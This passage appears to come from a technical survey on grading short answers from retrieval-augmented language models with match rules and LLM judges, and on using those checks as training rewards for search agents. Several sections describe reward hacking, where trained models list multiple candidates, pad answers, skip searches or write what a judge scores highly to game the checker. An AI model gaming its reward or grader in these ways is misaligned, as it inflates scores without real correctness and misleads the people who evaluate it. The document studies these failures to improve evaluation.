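| Same meaning in other words | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" | 50.3% |
| Question with many possible answers | Nature reserves in the Philippines, with only six in the references | 20.6% |
| Different level of detail | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% |
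| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | When the next episode of a series airs | 14% |

The first group includes full sentences that contain the reference, like the one about Michael Jordan. These made up 10.1% of all mismatches, and substring match would have accepted them. It would also have accepted some answers that only add a word or two, such as "in the Gospel of Luke" for "Gospel of Luke".

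LLM judges had a different problem. They sometimes accepted unattributable answers, which are wrong answers that no source supports. People judged 86 answers from the question-only version of InstructGPT wrong, and 47 of those were unattributable. Many were long and detailed. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, the model named Jack Nicholson and elaborated, although he won in 1976. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. Accepting those 30 added ten percentage points to the question-only version's score on the 301-question test, which helps explain why InstructGPT as judge ranked it first.

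Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be no substitute for human evaluation. Their results did suggest that model judges were improving, since GPT-4 made less than a third as many of these errors as InstructGPT. But GPT-4 also rejected "Jermaine Jackson" even though that exact name was among the question's reference answers.

Word-matching rules can rank models well. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), substring match ranked nine models on 400 TriviaQA questions almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, even though it often disagreed with people about individual answers. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models had all seen examples of short answers, so the rule probably made similar errors for each model. Rules like this are safer for ranking models that answer in a similar style than for estimating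 how often a model is right.

### How well LLM judges now agree with people

The best LLM judges agree with people much more closely than word-matching rules do. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,288 answers from eight models to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two reading-comprehension sets. The correlation with human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The judges did not noticeably favour answers from their own model family. This may be because judging against a reference leaves less room for taste than an open-ended comparison does.

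*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) reports the check closest to ordinary RAG questions. Llama 3.3 70B judged answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. An independent annotator who did not see the verdicts labelled 960 of these answers, half of them first drafts written without documents and half revisions based on retrieved passages. The judge agreed with the annotator on 93.2% of the drafts and 91.6% of the revisions.

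Results on other material are similar. *SciEGQA* (2025) uses questions about scientific papers, and *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents over long tasks. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) uses the open-answer part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

| Study | Judge | Answers checked by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
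| Kashani Motlagh and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 960, including 14 marked unsure | 93.2% and 91.6% |
| *SciEGQA* | Majority of five models, including GPT-5 | 200 | 92.0% |
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 92.7% |
| *Candidate supply and answer selection* | DeepSeek | 124 | 96.8% |

These agreement figures can mislead because they depend on how many answers are correct. If 90% are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time. Thakur and colleagues found judges with more than 90% agreement whose scores for a model were still over ten points off. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it discounts the agreement expected by chance. It was high in both *SciEGQA* (0.80) and *Return or Revise?* (0.83 to 0.86).

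When judges err, they seem to reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. This was true of the best judges that Thakur and colleagues tested on TriviaQA. Kamalloo and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored models 3.3 percentage points lower than humans did, on average. Both results come from judges released by 2024, so they may not hold for newer ones. Smaller judges may be stricter. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but the smaller judge was usually more likely to reject an unusual rewording.

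The judge's agreement with people varies by type of answer. Ho and colleagues found that its judgments had a correlation of 0.90 with human judgments for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations, where the judge was too lenient. For example, one question asks what profession two filmmakers shared, and the reference answer is "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the judge accepted and the human annotator rejected.

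### Hard cases

Judges need a policy on how much detail an answer must include, because people disagree about this. The quiz rules in *PEDANTS* reject "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference is "France". They are also strict about dates, so Li and colleagues counted it as an error when GPT-4 accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018". But Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date the 50th star was added to the American flag. Either policy is defensible, but a judge's agreement with people will depend on which one those people followed.

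Extra detail is harder to grade than missing detail. If the reference is "1960" and the model answers "July 4, 1960", the judge can confirm the year from the reference, but it has to check "July 4" from memory or accept it unchecked. Checking whether the documents support "July 4" is a separate step.

A single correct-or-incorrect verdict is often too crude for lists. In an example about Barack Obama's children, the judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Malia and Sasha" as the reference and counts both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect. That is reasonable for two names, but on a list of ten, an answer with nine correct items would get the same score as one with none.

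Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, grade lists item by item:

1. A program splits the reference and the answer into items.
2. It pairs the items one to one so that the total word overlap between them is as large as possible.
3. An LLM judge decides whether each pair matches. Items in the answer that have no partner count as wrong.
4. The program computes precision and recall from the accepted pairs and combines them into an F1 score.

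One of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's questions asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award, and the reference lists three. If a model names two of them and two other songs, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, for an F1 of about 0.57. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that a judge given the whole list at once tends to accept it if most items look plausible, and that such verdicts correlate poorly with human ones. When answer items are paired with reference items, an alias that shares no words with its correct match can be paired with the wrong item.

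An ambiguous question can have a good answer that the reference doesn't cover. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one judge error in 30 checked answers. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer named the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model's answer was that the two children have no names, and the judge accepted it although it didn't match the reference. Most readers would probably accept it too. If a dataset lists several readings of a question, the tester can give the judge the answer to each reading.

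References can also be wrong or out of date. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions for their human evaluation and dropped 39 because the reference was incorrect. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite earlier work that found outdated references for 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular datasets.

A judge's own knowledge can make its grading less reliable when the reference answer is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. Half of the test answers matched the reference and half did not, so guessing would give 50%. With randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions and from 98.0% to 70.9% on PopQA. The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the researchers chose a replacement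 that matched the judge's own belief, the accuracy gap between original and swapped references nearly vanished, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their memory than on the reference. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

This matters for RAG because its documents are often newer than the judge's training data. If a company changed its chief executive last month, the judge may reject an answer that gives the new name even when the reference gives it too. Newer models seem much less prone to this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the same experiment, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost far less than the ordinary version. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may not remove the risk, but it tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions when a text conflicts with its memory, not on grading. A tester can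 measure the problem by swapping some references and checking whether the verdicts change.

### A procedure for short answers

The errors described above suggest combining a word-matching rule with a judge and having people check a sample of the results.

1. Collect several accepted forms of each answer. TriviaQA and MuSiQue provide such lists, and Wikidata has alternative names for many people and places. In the SQuAD tests by Bulian and colleagues, using all available references instead of one raised token F1 by about 7.5 points without any change in the answers.
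2. Normalize the texts and accept every exact match. This is cheap and prevents the judge from rejecting an answer that is identical to the reference. Ho and colleagues got nearly the same scores whether their judge graded all answers or only those that failed exact match.
3. Give the remaining answers to an LLM judge, along with the question and all accepted forms. The instruction in *SciEGQA* is a good model. It tells the judge to accept equivalent answers and to reject any that contradict the reference, omit required information or introduce a substantive error. The tester should add the chosen policy on dates and lists, and a separate label for responses that decline to answer. In the tests by Ho and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B agreed best with people when the prompt left out the source passage.
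4. Have people label a random sample of all the answers without seeing the verdicts. They should set aside questions with wrong references and report how many there were.
5. Report the share of correct answers that the procedure rejected and the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

The two error rates make it possible to correct the final score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

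corrected accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The formula only makes sense if the two add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

In an invented example, people label 200 answers and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The procedure accepts 108 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. On the full test of 2,000 answers, it accepts 65%. The corrected accuracy is (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. The raw score is too low because most answers are correct and the procedure rejects a tenth of those. With the same error rates, the procedure would overstate accuracy on a test hard enough that the model's true accuracy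 was below about 33%, because it would accept more wrong answers than it rejected correct ones.

The correction is only as precise as the hand-labelled sample. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 77%, and grading more answers automatically would narrow it only a little. With an interval this wide, a three-point difference between two models would not be convincing.

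*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one hand-labelled sample to compare several models can bias the comparison, and even reverse its result, if the judge's error rates differ between the models. The InstructGPT results show how this could happen, because that judge overrated the version that wrote long answers and underrated the one that answered briefly. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own labelled sample, and a model needs a new one after it has been trained on the judge's verdicts.

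## Using answer matches as a training reward

The rules that grade answers in a test can also supply the reward in training. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used exact match as the entire reward for a model that runs its own searches, and many later search agents follow their recipe. Training repeats five steps:

1. The model reads a question and reasons about what it needs to know.
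2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers. The program runs the search and adds the retrieved passages to the context.
3. The model carries on, with further searches if it wants them, until it writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
4. A rule compares this answer with the reference. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
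5. GRPO, or an older algorithm called PPO, updates the model. PPO uses a second trained model to estimate the expected reward, where GRPO uses the group's average.

The training update excludes the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for format, and they avoided reward models because of the extra computation and because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward. Compared with various RAG baselines, the method produced relative gains in average results of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

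### One group under three rewards

Take the MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", with "pound sterling" as the only accepted answer. Suppose the model produces four rollouts, which are complete runs of searching and answering. In the first, it finds passages about Giles's death in Belfast and the currency of Northern Ireland, and answers "pound sterling". In the second, it gives the same answer from memory without searching. In the third, it finds the right passages but answers "British pound". In the fourth, it looks up the wrong person and answers "US dollar".

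The table gives each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | Exact match | Token F1 | Judge that accepts aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pound sterling", from documents | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 1 (+0.58) |
| "Pound sterling", from memory | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 1 (+0.58) |
| "British pound", from documents | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.30) | 1 (+0.58) |
| "US dollar" | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.51) | 0 (−1.73) |

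Exact match reinforces the memory answer, including the decision not to search. It suppresses "British pound" and also discourages the good searches that led to it, because every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. Token F1 reduces this mistake, and the judge corrects it. But all three rewards score the memory answer the same as the one from the documents.

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on exact match sometimes skip the search. In tests on seven datasets, 23.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's rollouts had no search, a repeated query or an invalid query. These rollouts ended in an exact match 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the others. Harder questions may explain part of that gap, since they could cause both bad searches and wrong answers.

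They address this by training in two stages. The first stage gives a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer, and the second returns to exact match. The share of faulty rollouts fell to 7.0%, and searches found the answer in 64.5% of cases instead of 59.5%. The memory answer about Billy Giles would receive no reward in the first stage but the full reward in the second. A model could also do well in both stages by searching and then ignoring what it found.

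### How checker errors weaken the reward

Gupta and Joshi describe a checker by its false-positive rate, measured among wrong answers, and its false-negative rate, measured among correct ones. A wrong answer therefore earns the false-positive rate on average, and a correct one earns 1 minus the false-negative rate. The difference between them is the useful signal:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

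Only this difference matters, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones. J also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the formula for correcting a judge's accuracy score. Dividing by the standard deviation also scales the rewards, so J alone does not give the exact size of an update.

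Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Checker (mathematics) | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0% | 10.4% | 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 |
| LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 |

The rule is clearly better here, but these figures do not apply to question answering, where a correct answer can take many more forms. Adlakha and colleagues found a 78% false negative rate for exact match, which would limit J to at most 0.22. They tested models that had not learned to answer briefly, so J should rise once training on exact match shortens the answers.

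J also depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. In the Billy Giles group, three answers are correct, and exact match rejects one of them and accepts no wrong answer, so J is 1 − 0 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the reward is meant only for correct answers that come from the documents, the memory answer becomes a false positive. Exact match then accepts one of the two bad answers and rejects one of the two good ones, so J is 0. Four answers are far too few to estimate error rates, but the example shows that a checker can be good at detecting correctness and useless for detecting reliance on documents.

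### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

The formula for J assumes that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer and equally likely to reject any correct one, which is true when its errors are random. A random error can push a single update in the wrong direction, but as long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones over many groups, so random errors mostly just slow learning.

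In one mathematics experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, where J was 0.4. Slower learning can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. In experiments on code generation, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

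An exploitable error depends on something the model can put in its answer. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that lists several candidates, as long as one is right. At first only 1% of wrong answers are such lists, so the false-positive rate is 1% and, if there are no false negatives, J is 0.99. On a hard question, four of five rollouts name a single wrong candidate and earn 0, while the fifth lists several, including the right one, and earns 1. Its advantage is +2, so training makes such lists more common. By the time they make up 90% of wrong answers, J has fallen to 0.10, although the checker hasn't changed.

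During this process, the training reward keeps rising while real accuracy either plateaus or collapses. In the arithmetic experiments Gupta and Joshi review, the damage from a fault planted in the checker depended on how often the model already produced the fault's trigger and how much advantage the trigger brought. One fault drove accuracy down to 0.6% and another left it at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. The model did not exploit a third fault, which worked only half the time. LLM judges can have such faults too, and some accept near-empty outputs.

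A model can also learn to avoid false negatives if they follow a pattern. With exact match, it can learn which names a dataset's answers use and write "pound sterling" even when its documents use "British pound". This raises the score without making the answer more correct or better supported.

### Exact match or token F1

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for their 0.8-billion-parameter model: exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor, which gives a reward of 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds, which control the order of the training data and the sampling of rollouts. The table shows average exact match on the seven benchmarks for the best checkpoint from the first 180 training steps.

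| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Exact match was the worst reward at every seed, even though it was also the test score. The best run used plain token F1 as the reward and trained for 310 steps, raising exact match from 9.2% to 35.2%.

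The evidence for this ranking is only suggestive. If the three rewards were equally good, exact match would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last all three times, and the chance that any one of the rewards would do so is 11%. Choosing checkpoints on the test questions adds noise, and Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain F1 at seed 44 clearly larger than that noise. With longer training at that seed, exact match recovered to 31.8%, so its low score may be partly due to slower early learning.

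Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match left too many groups without differences in reward. Early in training, just under 5% of rollouts matched exactly. If matches were equally likely on every question, about 79% of groups of five would contain none, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The true share was probably higher, because matches tend to cluster on easy questions. Token F1 can still rank the wrong answers in such a group by their word overlap with the correct answer. The researchers did not record how often groups had equal rewards, and they note that larger groups might solve the problem without a change to the reward.

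The model trained on exact match also failed to finish 22.8% of its multi-hop rollouts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, it answered correctly slightly more often than the other two models. Much of its deficit on multi-hop questions therefore seems to come from unfinished rollouts.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen2.5 models in the Search-R1 setting with PPO. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

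| Reward | Exact match score | Token F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% |

Training on plain token F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when F1 was the test score. When F1 training collapsed, the model answered less and less often, though the accuracy of the answers it did give remained fairly stable. Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute this to missing answers earning the same zero as wrong ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives both a zero and did not cause the same collapse. If anything, token F1 should give the model more reason to answer, since even a partly matching answer earns something.

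The penalties subtract 0.1 if the model never searches and another 0.1 if it gives no answer. They stopped the collapse and raised the results of F1 training slightly above those of exact-match training. But they do little to discourage answering from memory. In the Billy Giles group, the memory answer's reward would fall from 1 to 0.9 and its advantage from +0.90 to +0.76, so training would still reinforce it. The model could also avoid the search penalty by making a single pointless search.

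The two studies differ in model, algorithm and training data, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the ranking. Model size alone is unlikely to explain it. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared the two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model and also found token F1 better, though Jayadas and colleagues point out that it used only one seed. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on whether the model starts to avoid answering, and that nobody yet knows what causes this. It is therefore useful, when training with either reward, to track the share of rollouts that end in an answer as well as the reward.

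Training reward is a poor way to compare reward shapes. At seed 44, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three shapes but the lowest peak exact-match rate during training, because it also rewards well-formatted wrong answers.

### Rewards that favour lists

A model that isn't sure of an answer can list several, and substring match and token recall both give full credit if any of them is right. *MaskSearch* (2025) tried token recall as a reward, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant information. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the model then listed candidates within the limit. A model trained with a model-based reward scored 34.7 points higher than one trained with token recall alone, and 19.5 points higher than one trained with the length penalty added. The test was also graded by a model, so part of that gain could come from producing answers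 that model graders tend to score highly.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a similar problem with a reward it calls exact match. The model wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match gives no reward to an answer with any extra words, so the rule was probably closer to substring match. The researchers switched to token F1, which lowers the score for extra words.

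Token F1 still gives a model some incentive to list several answers. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two years, and one of them is the reference answer. Naming one year scores 0.5 on average, while writing both with nothing between them always scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. In the first 250 steps of the experiments by Xu, Lu and colleagues, answers were somewhat longer under token F1 than under exact match, with averages of 2.85 and 2.42. The researchers did not report whether lists were the reason.

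Extra rewards can bring the problem back. *LongTraceRL* (2026) added a rubric-based reward to an answer reward. When wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, the model tended to list names from the context that looked like the reference answer. Its average score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct answers could earn rubric credit.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, October 2026) reports that substring match misled a system that used no reinforcement learning. The system produces several candidate answers, some from the documents and some from the model's memory. A small classifier, the selector, estimates how likely each candidate is to be correct, and the system gives the highest-rated one or declines to answer. Pham and Tran first labelled the selector's training examples with substring match. The selector learned to prefer long candidates that named several entities,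 because substring match often labelled them as correct.

The test used the same lenient rule, so it hid the problem. Under a strict rule, the system's score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the comparison systems' scores moved by only a few points. Of the system's answers that the lenient rule had counted as correct, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a simple one-step reader. The selector could only choose among answers written by other parts of the system, but a model in reinforcement learning writes its own, so it has more freedom to exploit the same rule.

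### Comparing remedies

Pham and Tran used a language model without access to the reference answer to shorten each long candidate to the one entity it presented as the answer, then labeled the shortened candidates with a strict rule. When they later retrained the final selector with lenient labels, its score did not change with a Qwen model and fell by 1.4 points with a Llama model. Leaving the candidates at full length lowered the score by 0.4 points with Qwen and 4.1 with Llama. Strict labels probably mattered little by then because the shortened candidates contained few lists to exploit. Pham and Tran recommend that the rule for training labels be at least as strict as the test rule, and that testers compare answer lengths across systems.

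Stricter rules do not help with aliases. *SearchArt* (2026) handles them by applying a rule first and using an LLM judge as a fallback. The rule accepts exact matches, equal numbers and equal sets. If it can't decide, for instance because of an alias, a paraphrase or another language, the judge gives a score between 0 and 1. Answers the rule accepts therefore don't need the judge, and an alias such as "British pound" can still be rewarded.

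Whether the fallback improves J depends on both checkers. If the judge checks every answer the rule does not accept, and its error rates stay the same on those answers, the combination rejects a correct answer only when both checkers do, but it accepts every wrong answer the judge accepts. With the two MATH-500 checkers, J would be 1 − 0.336 − (0.104 × 0.162), or about 0.65, well below the rule's 0.896. In question answering, if exact match has 78% false negatives and a hypothetical judge has 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J would rise from 0.22 to 1 − 0.05 − (0.78 × 0.10), or about 0.87. A fallback judge is therefore most useful when the rule rejects many correct answers and the judge seldom accepts wrong ones.

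A small trained verifier can replace the judge and use less compute. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematics after finding that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule were correct. Early in training, the rule marked no response correct in half of the groups, while two language models that regraded the responses marked none correct in only 35%. The rule therefore discarded a training signal from most of the 15% of groups in which only the models found a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that adding the verifier improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the verifier's false-positive rate is unknown.

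A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that was far more accurate than a rule but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. They also describe a mathematics experiment in which a model learned to exploit a verifier that writes out its verdict, but not one that only classifies answers. If this holds for question answering, a classifier such as BEM may be a safer reward than a judge that writes text, although it would still tolerate invented details.

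All of these checkers need to be measured again as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted score alongside the reward. *SearchArt* keeps adding to a record of the ways its models have misled the judge, and its auditor uses that record to check later runs. An updated auditor must catch at least 95% of known cases and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of normal rollouts. The audit can expose answers that misled the judge, but a correct answer from memory would pass unless the auditor also checked where it came from.

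## Checking whether a correct answer was reached from the documents

A reward that compares only the final answer with the reference gives the same score to every rollout that ends in the same words, whether the model read the answer, remembered it or guessed it. In the Billy Giles group, the rollout that found passages about Belfast and the one that never searched both ended in "pound sterling". A better matching rule cannot separate them, because their final answers are identical. The other evidence in a rollout is the model's own reasoning, search queries and citations.

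Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, show how much a correctness score can hide. They had eight models diagnose heart patients from hospital records and explain each diagnosis. A small classifier compared the explanation with the patient's record and gave it a score from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The researchers then sorted the diagnoses into six groups:

| Support for the explanation | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
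|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| Below −0.5 | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

GPT-oss-20B diagnosed more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B, with an F1 of 46.0 against 38.2. But only 40.2% of its correct diagnoses were evidence-based, compared with 56.6% for Llama. The classifier labeled 26% of all GPT-oss-20B's diagnoses "lucky guesses", meaning they were correct but the explanation contradicted the record. That seems too many to all be real contradictions, so some are probably classifier errors.

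### Three links in a search agent's reasoning

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check the reasoning of search agents such as Search-R1. Their framework, VERITAS, scores three links between an agent's written thoughts and its searches, documents and answer:

- **Thought to search.** The query should follow from a gap in knowledge that the model has just described. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether it does, and a classifier trained to detect whether one text implies another gives a second opinion.
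- **Documents to thought.** The thought after a search should draw on the retrieved passages. The LLM judge rejects it if it ignores or contradicts them, or adds claims they do not support.
- **Thought to answer.** The last thought should support the final answer. A substring rule checks whether the answer appears in it. The researchers also tried the classifier here, but it often rejected short answers that followed perfectly well from the thought.

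For the Billy Giles question, a model might write that it needs to know where Giles died, then search for his place of death, which satisfies the thought-to-search link. If a passage names Belfast and the model writes "He died in Belfast, so I need the currency of Northern Ireland", the documents-to-thought link holds too. If the model then writes that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling and gives that as its answer, the substring rule accepts the last link even if the currency came from the model's training, because the rule doesn't use the passages. Only the documents-to-thought check compares the model's text with its evidence.

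These are the scores of four 7-billion-parameter models on Natural Questions, using the LLM judge for the first two links and the substring rule for the third:

| Model | Exact match | Thought to search | Documents to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
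| DeSA | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

With the format reward, which is given for correctly formatted output, exact match barely changed, but documents-to-thought faithfulness fell from 0.685 to 0.241. Exact match also barely changed on HotpotQA, where faithfulness fell from 0.564 to 0.236. Two-stage training improved the searches of DeSA, the model from *Beyond Outcome Reward*, but its thoughts seldom drew on what it found.

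Zhou and colleagues read some of the rollouts from the format-reward version. After a search, the model often stated what to look for next without discussing the passages. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, so its last thought rarely contained the answer. The low scores therefore partly reflect missing rather than false reasoning. A model can take an answer from a passage without writing that it did so, and these scores would count that as a failure.

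The size of the drop also depends on the judge. Claude is too slow and expensive to grade every rollout in training, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the documents-to-thought verdicts of an older version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This small judge agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of Search-R1's Natural Questions rollouts (kappa 0.69), but on only 73% of the rollouts from the format-reward version (kappa 0.38). Both judges found a large drop, though the small judge scored the format-reward version at 0.339 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it at 0.241. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand. The small judge matched 91 of the labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 85.

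### Rewarding the links

Zhou and colleagues then added two of the links to Search-R1's reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × documents to thought + 0.02 × thought to answer

The small judge scored the documents-to-thought link. The thought-to-search link was left out because Search-R1 already did well on it. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | Exact match | Documents to thought | Thought to answer |
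|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With documents to thought | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With thought to answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both links | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The documents-to-thought reward produced nearly all of the improvement. It raised the thought-to-answer score as much as rewarding that link directly did. Three repeat runs with this reward gave exact match scores of 0.442 to 0.446, so the gain of about 1.5 points over Search-R1 does not seem to come from one lucky run.

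The faithfulness gain is less certain, because the same small judge supplied both the reward and the final score. The model may have learned partly to reason from its passages and partly to write what this judge scores highly. The gain also varied by dataset, with documents-to-thought faithfulness rising from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The timing of the link rewards also mattered. In the runs above, the model trained on exact match alone for one pass through the questions, and the link rewards were then phased in over half a pass. When the researchers applied the documents-to-thought reward from the start, the documents-to-thought score reached 0.766 instead of 0.697, but exact match was 0.433 instead of 0.447. They call this reward hacking, which may be right, but exact match was still no lower than Search-R1's, and a model that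 read more carefully and explored less could produce the same numbers. Human labels or an independent judge would help to distinguish between these explanations.

With weights this small, the reward barely favors an answer drawn from the documents over the same answer recalled from memory. Suppose GRPO scores the Billy Giles group with this formula, and a rollout without documents gets no reward for the documents-to-thought link. If all the other links hold, the rewards are 1.07 for "pound sterling" from the documents, 1.02 for the same answer from memory, and 0.07 each for "British pound" and "US dollar". The advantages are about +1.05, +0.95, −1.00 and −1.00, so training would still reinforce the memory answer almost as strongly as the one from the documents. Zhou and colleagues, who used PPO, found that weights above 0.05 made the results worse.

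### Labels for single steps

A link can cover a long thought that mixes sound sentences with invented ones. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) labels reasoning one step at a time. Ten models received documents and a question and wrote numbered steps leading to an answer. The questions came from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic problems from exams, ReClor and LogiQA. A step is faithful if every claim it introduces is supported by the documents or follows logically from them.

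The researchers derived the error types from examples rather than choosing them in advance. A language model described in its own words what was wrong with more than 30,000 unfaithful steps. A program sorted the descriptions into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into eight types. They repeated the process with a model from another family and got the same eight.

| Questions | Error type | Example |
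|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Groundedness violation | No document says where a film director died. The step assumes Rome, partly because the only Polish embassy mentioned is there. |
| Multi-hop | Contradiction | The text says that the French won the Battle of Borodino. The step says that the Russians did. |
| Multi-hop | Confusion | The text gives different Dutch and Finnish names for a type of college. The step uses the Dutch name for both. |
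| Multi-hop | Evidence neglect | The text says when the Circus Maximus was built. The step claims that this information is missing. |
| Logic | Reversed reasoning | A group must unite to influence legislation. The step makes the inability to unite the requirement. |
| Logic | Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon. The step makes him a member of it. |
| Logic | Rule violation | The rules say that Berto does not go to Canada. The step sends him there. |
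| Logic | Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas. The step says that every advance does. |

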